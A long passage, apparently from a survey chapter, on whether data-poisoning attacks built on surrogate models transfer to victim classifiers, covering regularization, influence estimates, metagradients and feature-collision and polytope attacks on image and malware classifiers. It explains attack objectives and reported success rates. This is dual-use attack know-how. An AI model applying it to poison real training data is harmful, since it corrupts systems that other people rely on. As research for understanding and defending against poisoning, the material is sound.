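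Strong regularization again reduced the damage from poison built using the victim itself at a 5% share, although the difference was not significant for logistic regression ($p$ = 0.10). Averaged over all victims, weakly and strongly regularized surrogates did not differ significantly for any learner ($p$ = 0.11 for the RBF SVM, 0.21 for logistic regression, and 0.75 for both the linear SVM and the ridge classifier). Each test compared the two surrogates on ten data splits, and a $p$-value of 0.75 would result if one surrogate won six splits and the other four. Demontis and colleagues suggest that the small training sets explain the lack of a clear difference.

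These averages can hide an effect of matching, because a surrogate that does well against similar victims and badly against dissimilar ones may end up with an ordinary average. This seems to have happened with the linear SVMs, where the two surrogates had nearly identical averages at 20% poison, 25% and 26%. The weakly regularized victim's error was 47% with poison from the matching surrogate and 23% with poison from the other. For the strongly regularized victim, the corresponding errors were 30% and 19%. The matching surrogate also did at least slightly more damage in seven of the eight same-algorithm comparisons on faces. The choice of surrogate would therefore matter little to an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's regularization, but could matter a lot to one who can estimate it, and Demontis and colleagues recommend that attackers try to do so.

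### Random forests and neural networks

Demontis and colleagues also tested the poisons on victims they could not attack directly: random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees, and three small neural networks. On digits, the forests' error was 5% without poison and never exceeded 6% with it, regardless of the surrogate or the amount of poison.

The networks' results depended on the surrogate. At a 20% share, poison from strongly regularized logistic and ridge surrogates had essentially no effect on the networks' errors, which stayed at 3–5%. Poison from the weakly regularized linear SVM raised their errors from 4% to 10–12%. Demontis and colleagues offer the possible explanation that forests and networks have enough capacity to fit a few strange-looking points without changing how they classify everything else. Poisons from strongly regularized surrogates look the strangest,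 so a flexible victim could isolate them most easily.

This resistance was much weaker on faces. Poison from strongly regularized logistic regression, which was harmless to the networks on digits, roughly doubled the errors of two of them, from 16–17% to 33%. The forests' errors rose from 21–22% to 30–31%. Capacity does not obviously explain this, since the victims were similarly flexible in both experiments. The small training sets and the harder task may have left the victims with less reliable clean data to offset the poison, but the experiment does not separate these possibilities.

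In an earlier study, Muñoz-González and colleagues also found that poisons from linear models had limited effects on networks. They compared logistic regression, Adaline (another linear classifier) and a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons on detecting spam emails and ransomware, software that encrypts files and demands payment. They used their method, *back-gradient optimization*, which traces a limited number of training steps backwards and adds up how the poison point affected each weight update. It reconstructs the earlier weights along the way instead of storing them.

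Each training set had 100 examples, to which the attacker added up to 20 poisons. In the transfer tests, the attacker knew the victim's training data and lacked only its learning algorithm, so these tests are easier than those of Demontis and colleagues. Poisons transferred between the two linear classifiers with little loss of effect. Poisons built on the linear classifiers did less damage to the network, though still a noticeable amount, and poisons built on the network did much less damage to the linear classifiers. These results only indirectly support the idea that surrogate and victim should have similar complexity, because the study changed the type of model and not its regularization.

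Muñoz-González and colleagues then tried a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, adding 10 poisoned digits to 1,000 training digits. Poison built on the network itself barely increased its error. The same attack on logistic regression raised the error from 2% to 4.3%, while randomly mislabelled digits raised it only to 2.1%. Poison built on logistic regression had no effect on the network. Poison built on the network affected logistic regression about as much as random mislabelling, but this is weak evidence about transfer because the poison had not worked on the network either. The poison was also only 1% of the training data, so it is unclear whether the network would have resisted more.

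### Targeted poisons and the FAIL framework

Suciu and colleagues studied transfer for targeted poisons, which aim to change the label given to a particular target rather than lower accuracy in general. They used their FAIL framework to take away one kind of attacker knowledge or control at a time. Their attack, StingRay, copies training examples that already have the label the attacker wants the target to receive, then alters the copies to share features with the target while keeping their original label. To poison an Android malware detector, for example, the attacker adds permissions and other features of a malicious app to harmless apps. A detector trained on these apps may then treat the shared features as signs of a harmless app.

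The malware detector was a linear SVM, and an attacker with full knowledge succeeded in 50% of 1,717 attacks. The table shows the results when the attacker had to build the poison on a less accurate surrogate. The third column includes only poisons that also worked on the surrogate, assuming the attacker would not release the others. The last column includes every poison.

| What differs about the surrogate | Success on the surrogate | Success on the victim | Success if the attacker releases every poison |
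| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SVM settings | 38% | 35% | 48% |
| Training algorithm for the linear model | 42% | 33% | 42% |
| Only a tenth of the training data | 69% | 27% | 27% |
| Only 60% of the features | 77% | 12% | 13% |
| Only 20% of the features | 79% | 3% | 5% |

The surrogate with different SVM settings had stronger regularization than the victim. Suciu and colleagues take its results as a sign that regularization can blunt individual poisons, though an attacker may compensate by adding more of them. But the experiment changed only the surrogate. The final column shows that the poisons were nearly as effective as those built with full knowledge. The attacker lost most by discarding poisons that failed on the surrogate but would have worked on the victim. A surrogate with mismatched regularization can thus produce effective poisons but still be a poor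 guide to which ones will work on the victim.

Missing features and data reduced attack success much more than the wrong settings did. They also made the surrogate misleading in the opposite direction, by overstating success. With 20% of the features, 79% of attacks seemed to work on the surrogate, but only 3% worked on the victim. Complexity matching therefore matters most to an attacker who already has suitable data and knows what the victim's inputs look like.

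StingRay also transferred well between neural networks of different sizes. An attacker with full knowledge of an image classifier succeeded in 70% of attacks. The success rate was 65% when the surrogate had one layer fewer and 67% when some of its layers had half as many neurons. With 100 attacks per test, differences this small could be due to chance. Under similar mismatches, the success rate of an evasion attack in the same study fell from 80% to 10% and 20%. The evasion test used handwritten digits and a separate network, so the comparison is rough, but it is evidence that poisons don't always transfer less well than evasion attacks.

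### Some datasets resist poisoning

The differences between digits and faces suggest that the victim's data may matter as much as its regularization. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) investigates why linear classifiers resist the best known availability poisons on some datasets without any defence. It analyses the strongest possible attack on data drawn from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and proves that linear learners can be robust if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can choose poison points only from a small region.

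Intuitively, a boundary between two tight, distant groups can move a long way before it misclassifies many points, while even a small movement affects many points if the groups overlap or spread widely. Restricting where the poison can go limits how far it can pull the boundary. Suya and colleagues report that these properties largely explain why the same attacks do much more damage on some benchmark datasets than on others.

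A high error on the victim may therefore reflect the dataset more than the surrogate, since a poor surrogate might look effective on a fragile dataset and a well-matched one might look useless on a robust dataset. Demontis and colleagues avoided this problem within each experiment by comparing surrogates on the same victims and data, but the size of an effect on digits is still not a reliable guide to its size on other datasets.

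### When the developer retunes the regularization

The comparisons above of weakly and strongly regularized victims all keep the regularization setting fixed while the poison changes. Developers usually choose that setting by trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on validation data, and poison in the training set can change which value is best. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) argues that ignoring this change makes learning algorithms look more vulnerable than they are and regularization look less useful.

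The one-weight model from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose the clean data are ten numbers, all equal to 1, and training adds a penalty of $\lambda\theta^2/2$. The trained weight is the sum of the numbers divided by $10+\lambda$. Without poison, the best choice is $\lambda=0$, which gives the correct weight of 1. Now suppose that the attacker replaces one of the numbers with 11:

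$$\theta=\frac{9+11}{10+\lambda}.$$

If the developer leaves $\lambda$ at 0, the weight doubles to 2. If the developer retunes it on clean validation data, the best value is $\lambda=10$, which returns the weight to 1 and removes all the damage. The best value depends on the poison, so no single amount of regularization is right for comparing victims.

In this example, setting $\lambda=10$ in advance would have reduced the weight to 0.5 on clean data, so the protection worsens the fit when there is no attack. An attacker who expects the developer to retune can also replace one number with −9 instead of 11, which makes the sum zero and therefore the weight zero for every $\lambda$. The penalty can only shrink the weight, so it cannot undo a poison that makes the weight too small.

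Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore include the regularization strength in the attack problem. The attacker chooses poison to increase the error, the regularization strength is set to reduce it, and the model trains on the poisoned data with that strength. In logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, they found that the penalty dampened the attacks. An earlier paper from the same group, *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), reports that poison strongly affects the regularization strength the developer ends up with. It also finds a trade-off between robustness and accuracy as regularization gets stronger. Contrary to an earlier study, it concludes that the penalty helps, and it attributes the benefit to more stable learning.

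These results support the first prediction, that regularization protects victims, but they complicate the advice to match the surrogate to the victim. An attacker might correctly estimate how strongly a developer regularizes a model on clean data and build the poison on a matching surrogate. But if the developer then retunes on the poisoned data, the regularization strength may change, and the surrogate would no longer match. The attacker would have to match the strength the developer will choose after the attack, which depends on the poison itself.

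## Why retraining breaks the theory taken from evasion

A poisoning victim's weights change whenever the attacker changes the poison. The formula adapted from evasion is therefore reliable only if the retrained weights change almost linearly with the poison, which stops being true after a moderate change, even for very simple learners.

### One poison point in ridge regression

Consider a model with a single weight $w$ that gives an input $x$ the score $wx$ and classifies it by the sign of that score. The clean data are ten points at 0.5 with label +1 and ten points at −0.5 with label −1. Training minimises half the sum of squared differences between scores and labels, plus a penalty of $5w^2/2$. On the clean data this gives $w=1$, which classifies every point correctly.

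The attacker adds one poison point with the label −1 and chooses its position $x$. Setting the derivative of the training objective to zero gives the retrained weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{10-x}{10+x^2}.$$

The attacker wants a low weight, because a negative weight misclassifies all the clean points. A poison point at $x=0$ has no effect, and the weight's slope there is −0.1, so the linear theory predicts a weight of $1-0.1x$. For a more strongly regularized victim, with a penalty of $95w^2/2$, the 10 in the denominator becomes 100 and the predicted weight becomes $0.1-0.01x$.

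| Position of the poison | Weak penalty: actual weight | Weak penalty: forecast | Strong penalty: actual weight | Strong penalty: forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| 20 | −0.02 | −1.0 | −0.020 | −0.100 |

For the weakly regularized victim, the forecast underestimates the poison's effect when the poison is at 3 and greatly overestimates it at 20. The $-x$ in the numerator pulls the weight down, while the $x^2$ in the denominator, which is the poison's own contribution to the Hessian, shrinks the weight towards zero. At a distant point, even a small weight produces a large score and therefore a large squared error, so training keeps the weight near zero. The weight reaches its minimum of −0.024 when the poison is at about 20.5, then returns towards zero as the poison moves further out.

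The evasion formula is exact for this linear model. If the weight stays at 1, moving a test input by 20 changes its score by 20.

Strong regularization makes the forecast more accurate for moderate changes. At $x=3$, the error is 33% of the clean weight for the first victim and 6% for the second. Demontis and colleagues make a similar point about evasion, where strong regularization can keep the linear approximation accurate for larger perturbations. But at $x=20$ the forecast is poor for both victims. Both weights also change sign at $x=10$, even though the second victim's initial poisoning gradient is ten times smaller.

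### Gradients that disagree at the start

Suppose the attacker uses the strongly regularized model as the surrogate and the weakly regularized one as the victim. Their input gradients agree perfectly for evasion because both clean weights are positive, so the same change to an input lowers both scores. In poisoning, however, moving a poison point right from $x=-2$ lowers the surrogate's weight but at first raises the victim's, from 0.86 at −2 to 1 at −1, so the cosine between their poisoning gradients there is −1. Differences in regularization can thus misalign poisoning gradients even when input gradients agree, which may partly explain why matching the victim's regularization mattered more for poisoning than for evasion.

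Yet the attack succeeds. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient in small steps moves right and stops at about 24, where the victim's weight is −0.02 and every clean point is misclassified. An attacker who follows the victim's own gradient from −2 moves left. The victim's weight then shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so the clean points stay correctly classified. The surrogate's response is smoother, so its gradient leads the attacker past a hump in the victim's response that would have turned them back. Demontis and colleagues suggested the same mechanism to explain the cases where their surrogate-built poisons beat victim-built ones.

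### Several poisons at once

Attackers usually need many poison points, and their effects are not additive. In the weakly regularized example, one poison at 3 lowers the weight by 0.63. Adding the effects of two such poisons would give a weight of −0.26, which misclassifies every clean point. Retraining on both actually gives a weight of 4/28, or 0.14, which misclassifies none of them. The second poison moves the weight less because the first has already raised the Hessian.

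Attackers can optimise poisons in sequence, as Demontis and colleagues describe, so each new point is tuned to a surrogate that the earlier points have already changed. If the victim responded differently to those earlier points, the later ones are tuned to the wrong model, and the mismatch can accumulate.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed groups of training examples, retrained, and compared the actual effects with predictions made by adding up estimates for individual examples. The predictions were often far off in size but correlated well with the actual effects, so an attacker could still use them to rank candidate groups. However, their analysis showed that the correlation need not hold in general, and an attacker who optimises poison against the estimates may end up with the kind of group for which the estimates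 fail.

### Many solutions to the same training problem

Unlike ridge regression, deep networks have many solutions for the same poisoned dataset. A model with two weights shows why this matters. It gives the input $(a,b)$ the score $w_1a+w_2b$, and its only training example is $(1,1)$ with label 1, so any two weights that sum to 1 fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent from the starting weights $(1,-1)$ ends at $(1.5,-0.5)$, and from $(-1,1)$ it ends at $(-0.5,1.5)$. The first model gives the test input $(1,-1)$ a score of 2 and the second gives it −2, so the two models put it in opposite classes even though both have zero training loss.

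A small penalty on the weights would leave this linear model with a single solution, but a deep network would generally still have many. Some of these differ in ways that don't matter for transfer. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's predictions. Transfer becomes harder when solutions fit the poisoned data equally well but give different predictions for the attacker's target.

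In *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) classify the poisoning of deep networks as a problem with "multiple inner minima". They consider the set of all models whose loss on the poisoned training data is below some threshold, including models that differ in initialization, training algorithm and architecture. A poison built on one model may work only on part of this set. They therefore aim to make the poison effective even on the model in the set where it works least well, though they can only approximate this model.

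Poisoning success varies with the target image as well as with the victim's position in this set. Xu and colleagues report that measurements on clean models alone can separate test images that are easy to poison from those that are hard, so some of the differences between targets must come from the images and not from chance in initialization.

### Influence estimates in deep networks

Influence functions, the estimates by Koh and Liang that matched retraining closely for logistic regression, use the same approximation as the poisoning gradient. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi tested them on neural networks of various sizes and found them fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Their accuracy also varied considerably between test points, and for some networks depended on training with a penalty on the weights.

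Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that retraining is often the wrong standard of comparison. Part of the discrepancy arises because the retrained network starts from scratch, whereas the estimate describes a small adjustment to an already trained network. They found that influence estimates are often good approximations of the result of changing the weight on a training example while penalising large changes in the network's parameters and predictions.

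The reply supports using influence functions for purposes such as finding mislabelled examples, but it is less helpful for poisoning. A victim trained from scratch does not start from the surrogate's trained weights, and nothing keeps its predictions close to the surrogate's. The quantity that Bae and colleagues identify seems closer to the effect of briefly fine-tuning a model the attacker knows, so influence estimates may be a better guide for victims trained that way.

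### Networks that absorb the poison

Adding a second feature to the ridge example shows how a flexible victim could absorb a poison, as Demontis and colleagues suggested. The new feature is 0 for all clean points and 10 for the poison, whose original feature is still 3. It represents anything peculiar to the poison, such as an odd background pattern. The model now has two weights, each with the weak penalty.

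After retraining, the model gives the poison a score of −0.82, close to its label of −1. But the weight on the original feature is 0.95, barely below its clean value of 1, because most of the change in the score comes from the weight on the new feature. In the one-weight model, the weight falls to 0.37, yet the poison still gets a score of 1.1, which has the wrong sign. A surrogate without the new feature would therefore predict serious damage to a victim that has it, when the actual damage is almost none.

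This protection depends on the poison differing from the clean data in at least one feature, because otherwise the model could not fit the two separately. Capacity alone therefore does not necessarily make a network safe, and later attacks have done substantial damage to large networks.

### Weights that a small poison cannot reach

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) found in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that, for many classifiers, an attacker can produce some weights only by adding more than a certain number of poisoned points. The linear formula has no such threshold, since it implies that an attack with half the budget does half the damage.

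They start with weights $\theta$ that classify badly and ask whether training could end there. At $\theta$, the clean data have an average parameter gradient $g_{\text{clean}}$, which would normally move the weights away. The poison has to cancel it. If there are $r$ poison points for every clean point, the condition is

$$g_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+r\,g_{\text{poison}}(\theta)=0.$$

A single poison point could do this if its gradient could be arbitrarily large. In least-squares regression, with or without regularization, the gradient can be arbitrarily large when the attacker can choose any input and any label. In the ridge example, a poison point with label −1 cannot push the weight below −0.024, but a single point at 4 with label −9 brings it to exactly −1.

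Logistic regression has a limit. To hold the weights at $\theta$, the poison usually has to push them outward, away from zero, and only points that $\theta$ classifies correctly push in that direction. Moving such a point further out helps at first, but the gradient of its loss soon fades because the model is already confident about it. The product of $\theta$ and a poison point's gradient can therefore never fall below about −0.28. This gives a minimum ratio of poison to clean points:

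$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\theta^{\top}g_{\text{clean}}(\theta)}{0.28},\;0\right\}.$$

For example, suppose that every clean point is at 1 with label +1, and the attacker wants a weight of −1. The threshold is about 2.6 poison points per clean point. A weight of −0.1 misclassifies the same points less confidently, and its threshold is only 0.19, but reaching it with so few points requires poison inputs about 13 units from zero. If inputs must stay between −1 and 1, the attacker needs 1.1 poison points per clean point to reach a weight of −0.1.

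Lu and colleagues saw the same effect of confidence on handwritten digits. When they halved the target weights for a logistic regression, the threshold fell from 1.15 to 0.54, and the accuracy lost to poison equal to 3% of the clean data rose from 23 to 44 percentage points.

For neural networks, they proved only a necessary condition, based on the last layer. A poison must meet this condition to produce the chosen weights, but meeting it does not guarantee that it will. Even if the gradient is zero at those weights, training from a random start may end at different ones.

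To test the thresholds, they first altered a trained model's weights directly to make it inaccurate. They then used an attack called *Gradient Canceling* to search for poison that would make training stop at those altered weights. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, and the amount of poison relative to the clean data.

| Victim and dataset | Threshold $\tau$ | 3% poison | 10% poison | 100% poison | Weights altered directly |
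| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 1.15 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.98 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 24.8 |

Poison well below the threshold still caused much of the damage. Below the threshold, poisoning cannot produce one exact set of weights, but other bad weights may be easier to reach. The thresholds in the table also come from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more indicative in practice. The bound they could prove for ten classes is about four times lower.

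The attack also depended on inputs outside the normal range of the data. Restricting the poison digits to that range reduced the loss at 3% poison from about 23 to 11 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 points for the convolutional network.

These experiments do not test transfer because they assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture, which Lu and colleagues list as a limitation. But the thresholds depend on the clean data and the model, which suggests one way transfer could fail. A budget could be large enough to produce a harmful change in the surrogate but too small to produce the corresponding change in the victim. The cosine between two gradients would not reveal this.

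### Differentiating through the whole training run

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues avoid several of these problems by differentiating the training run instead of its ideal solution. Once the initial weights, batch order and other random choices are fixed, a training run produces one set of final weights, even if many other sets fit the data equally well. Like back-gradient optimization, the method works backwards through the updates to find the effect of each poison pixel, but it covers the whole run. They call the result a *metagradient*, and computing it does not require training to reach a minimum or the Hessian to be invertible.

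The backward pass needs the weights from every step, which would take too much storage for a large model. The REPLAY algorithm saves the weights from only some steps and reruns parts of training to recover the rest. For a run of $T$ steps, both the storage and the number of times the algorithm has to repeat the run grow with the logarithm of $T$.

For standard training procedures, even exact metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimisation. Engstrom and colleagues trace this to a jagged relationship between the training data and the final model, in which the slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of a slightly larger change. This is a more basic problem for the linear theory than inaccurate influence estimates, because it remains even when the gradient is exact.

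They therefore changed the training procedure to make the relationship smoother. They replaced max pooling with average pooling, moved the batch normalization layers (which rescale a network's internal values) before the activation functions, and divided the final layer's output by ten. The attack alternated between training this network on the current poison and using the metagradient to update the poison so that the network's validation loss increased. Each round used new initial weights and a new order of the training data, so the poison could not depend on a single run.

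On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues changed 1,000 of 40,000 training images, or 2.5%. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, lower than the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by less than one point in the same test. Lu and colleagues had reported much larger losses, but Engstrom and colleagues required every poisoned image to be valid, with pixels in the normal range. Their attacker could change images freely within that range and could also change labels, so this was not a clean-label attack. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the earlier belief, mentioned by Demontis and colleagues, that a network's ability to memorise individual examples makes it much more resistant to availability poisoning.

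Engstrom and colleagues also trained a standard network, without the smoothing changes, on the same poison. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a loss of 10.2 points compared with about 14 on the smoother network, so roughly 70% of the damage transferred. The two networks are similar, so the result is only weak evidence about victims with very different architectures. But it does show that a surrogate can be useful even to an attacker with full access to the victim. Such an attacker could have computed the standard network's exact metagradients and probably found them useless, whereas the smoother surrogate's gradients led to an effective poison.

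## Feature-collision poisons and the shared feature extractor

Retraining is much less of an obstacle when the developer freezes a pretrained feature extractor that the attacker also has. The attacker then only has to predict how the poison will change the new last layer, a linear classifier. Reusing an extractor this way is called *transfer learning*, which is unrelated to the transfer of poisons.

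### Matching the target's features

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced an attack for this setting called *feature collision*. Suppose the attacker wants a network to mistake one photograph of a fish, $x_t$, for a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary photograph of a dog, $x_b$, and looks for a poison image

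$$x_p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-x_b\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector that the extractor produces for an image $x$. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the fish's. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, so that a human still labels it a dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two.

The last layer gives each image a score $s(x)=w^{\top}\phi(x)+b$, and a positive score means "dog". The scores of the poison and the target can differ only as far as their features do:

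$$s(x_t)\;\ge\;s(x_p)-\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x_t)-\phi(x_p)\rVert.$$

If the poison's score is 2 and $w$ has length 0.5, the last layer labels as a dog any image whose features are less than 4 units from the poison's. The distance between poison and target depends only on $\phi$, so with a frozen extractor it is the same for the surrogate and the victim. The attack can still fail if the last layer doesn't fit the poison, or fits it with too small a margin.

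Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, with a new last layer trained on 900 dogs and 900 fish. The attack succeeded on all 1,099 targets with one poison image each, and accuracy on other images fell by 0.2% on average. Koh and Liang's influence-based attack had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not typical. Their last layer had more weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit almost any set of labels, including the poison's.

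### How training the extractor undoes the collision

Suppose images have two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and $b$ is 0 in every clean image. The extractor computes a single feature, $a+10b$. Dogs have $a=0$, most fish have $a=3$, and the target fish has $a=2$. Without poison, a boundary halfway between the classes, at 1.5, classifies the target as a fish. The attacker takes a dog and changes $b$ to 0.2, which gives it the same feature value as the target, 2. With a frozen extractor, any boundary that classifies the poison as a dog and the other fish as fish must lie between 2 and 3, so it classifies the target as a dog.

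If the developer also trains the extractor, training can lower the weight on $b$ from 10 to 0 without affecting any clean image. The poison's feature then falls to 0, where the other dogs are, while the target's feature stays at 2.

The example also shows why a collision may not transfer to a separately trained extractor. Clean data don't determine the weight on $b$, so another network could have a weight of 2. The poison's feature would then be 0.4, and a boundary halfway between 0.4 and 3 would leave the target classified as a fish.

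Shafahi and colleagues saw a real network separate poison and target in this way. They took a small network pretrained on CIFAR-10, added one poison frog image aimed at an aeroplane image, and continued training all the layers. The two images' features overlapped at first, but training moved the frog's features back among those of other frogs and left the aeroplane's among those of other aeroplanes. The last layer's boundary barely moved, whereas in the InceptionV3 experiment it had rotated by 23 degrees on average.

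To make the collision harder to undo, the attack used 50 poisons and blended a faint copy of the target, at up to 30% opacity, into each one. In the two-pixel example, blending would change $a$ as well as $b$, and the extractor can't ignore $a$ without losing the ability to tell dogs from fish. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. But the victim started from weights that the attacker knew and trained for only ten epochs at a low learning rate, so this result is little evidence about whether the attack works on victims trained from scratch.

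### Surrounding the target

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's extractor can try to make the poison collide with the target in several surrogates at once. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, argue that this is too strict, because it constrains hundreds or thousands of feature values for every poison. Their *Convex Polytope* attack only requires a weighted average of the poisons' features to match the target's. With $k$ poisons $x_j$ and $m$ surrogate extractors $\phi_i$, it minimises

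$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert\phi_i(x_t)-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j^{(i)}\phi_i(x_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_i(x_t)\rVert^2}$$

over the poisons and the weights $c_j^{(i)}$. The weights cannot be negative, must sum to 1 for each surrogate, and may differ between surrogates. The poisons must stay within the perturbation bound. All the possible weighted averages together form a *convex polytope* with the poisons at its corners, such as a line segment for two poisons or a triangle for three.

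If the target lies inside the polytope, its score is the same weighted average of the poisons' scores, $s(x_t)=\sum_j c_j\,s(x_j)$. A linear classifier that gives every poison a positive score therefore gives the target a positive score too. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the target lies outside the polytope, some linear classifier separates it from all the poisons.

They argue that a polytope tolerates more mismatch between extractors than a single collision. Suppose the attack still works when the target is up to 1 unit from its intended position. With feature collision, the target must lie within 1 unit of a poison, an area of about 3.1 in two dimensions. With two poisons 6 units apart, it can lie anywhere within 1 unit of the segment between them, an area of about 15.1.

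The guarantee probably rarely holds for an unseen extractor. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, and a feature space may have hundreds, so almost any mismatch between extractors moves the target off the polytope. The attack's success then depends on how far the target is from the polytope.

Evidence for the extra tolerance is mixed. Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image horizontally after building the poisons, which changes its features. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 40%. This fits the argument, although the two attacks used different networks and training procedures. In a test under the same conditions with a shared frozen extractor, Convex Polytope did better with 25 poisons (33% against 22%) but much worse with 250 (49% against 93%). On unseen architectures, 250 poisons gave success rates of 5% for Convex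 Polytope and 17% for feature collision. One possible reason for Convex Polytope's weaker results with 250 poisons is that a few can be enough to surround the target. The rest may then get weights near zero, so that the attack barely alters them.

### Centring the target

Convex Polytope also stops improving the poisons once the target reaches the edge of the polytope, where a small mismatch can push it out again. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fix every weight at $1/k$, so that the attack draws the target towards the centre:

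$$\min_{\{x_j\}}\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert\phi_i(x_t)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi_i(x_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert\phi_i(x_t)\rVert^2}.$$

The table compares the three objectives for a single feature, with two poisons at −3 and 3. It leaves out the constants and the limits on pixel changes.

| Attack | Loss if the target is at 0 | Loss if the target is at 2.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 18 | 34.8 |
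| Convex Polytope | 0 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 0 | 8.4 |

Convex Polytope treats target positions of 0 and 2.9 as equally good. But if the victim's extractor shifts the target 0.2 to the right, a target at 2.9 leaves the segment, while one at 0 stays well inside.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether Bullseye Polytope improves on Convex Polytope because it centres the target or just because it fixes the weights. They compared equal weights with nine sets of fixed but unequal ones. More even weights generally gave higher success rates, especially on unseen architectures, which supports the centring explanation. Fixing the weights also cut the average time to build a set of poisons from 1,002 minutes to 47.

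### Transfer to unseen extractors

Zhu et al. and Aghakhani et al. used nearly the same test. The surrogates and victims were networks pretrained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. The developer then trained the victim on 500 more images, including five poisoned ship images whose pixels had been altered by up to about 25 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker wanted the victim to classify a frog as a ship. Some victims had the same architectures as the surrogates but different weights, and others had architectures that none of the surrogates used.

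When the developer trained only the last layer, feature collision did not succeed more than half the time on any victim. Convex Polytope succeeded close to or above 50% of the time on most victims. In shorter runs by Aghakhani and colleagues, Convex Polytope averaged 37% over eight victims and Bullseye Polytope averaged 43%. With ten poisons, Convex Polytope averaged 51% and Bullseye Polytope 58%.

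With five poisons, Bullseye Polytope's success rate stayed between 40% and 43% as the bound on pixel changes rose from about 13 levels to 77. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most failures occurred because the developer's data contained clean frog images whose features were close to the target's. Adding poisons helps because they can outnumber those images. In many failures, the victim model also classified some poisons as frogs, so the polytope guarantee did not apply.

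The surrogates and victims in these tests had trained on the same 48,000 images. When Aghakhani and colleagues pretrained them on separate sets of images, the success rates of both polytope attacks fell to 20–25%, and centring the target gave hardly any advantage. So the similarity between extractors that these attacks rely on seems to come partly from shared training data.

The attacks were less reliable under *end-to-end fine-tuning*, in which the developer fine-tunes all the layers. Convex Polytope almost always failed if it used only the features entering the last layer. Its success rate was zero on ResNet-50, one of the surrogate architectures, and highest on ResNet-18, which was not a surrogate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that networks that generalise better can learn to distinguish the poisons from the target.

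They therefore changed the attack to surround the target at several depths of the network. Success rates then rose above 60% on all victims that shared an architecture with a surrogate, but GoogLeNet, which has a quite different design, remained very hard to poison. In tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, centring the target at each depth raised the average success rate by another 18 percentage points, a larger gain than for frozen extractors. However, these victims started from pretrained weights, so training had less room to undo the poison than it would have had from scratch.

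### Three attacks on one benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark because the original tests of these attacks differed too much to compare. Every attack gets the same randomly chosen targets and base images and may change pixels by at most 8 levels. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the attacker has one ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The developer freezes an extractor and trains a last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 (1%) are poisons. The poison budget is also 1% when the victim is trained from scratch.

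Aghakhani and colleagues later tested the benchmark's published poisons on another ResNet-18 with different weights. The table's third column shows those results.

| Attack | Same frozen extractor | Same architecture, different weights | Other architectures, frozen | From scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 22% | 6% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 7% | 0.7% |
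| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 10% | 8.5% | 2.3% |

Different weights alone reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 85% to 10%, and changing the architecture as well made little further difference. An attacker who knows only the architecture is hardly better off than one who doesn't know it. The paper's appendix shows the same overall pattern at lower rates for two other attacks. Feature collision's success rate was 16% on the same extractor and 3.5% on other architectures, and Convex Polytope's was 24% and 4.5%.

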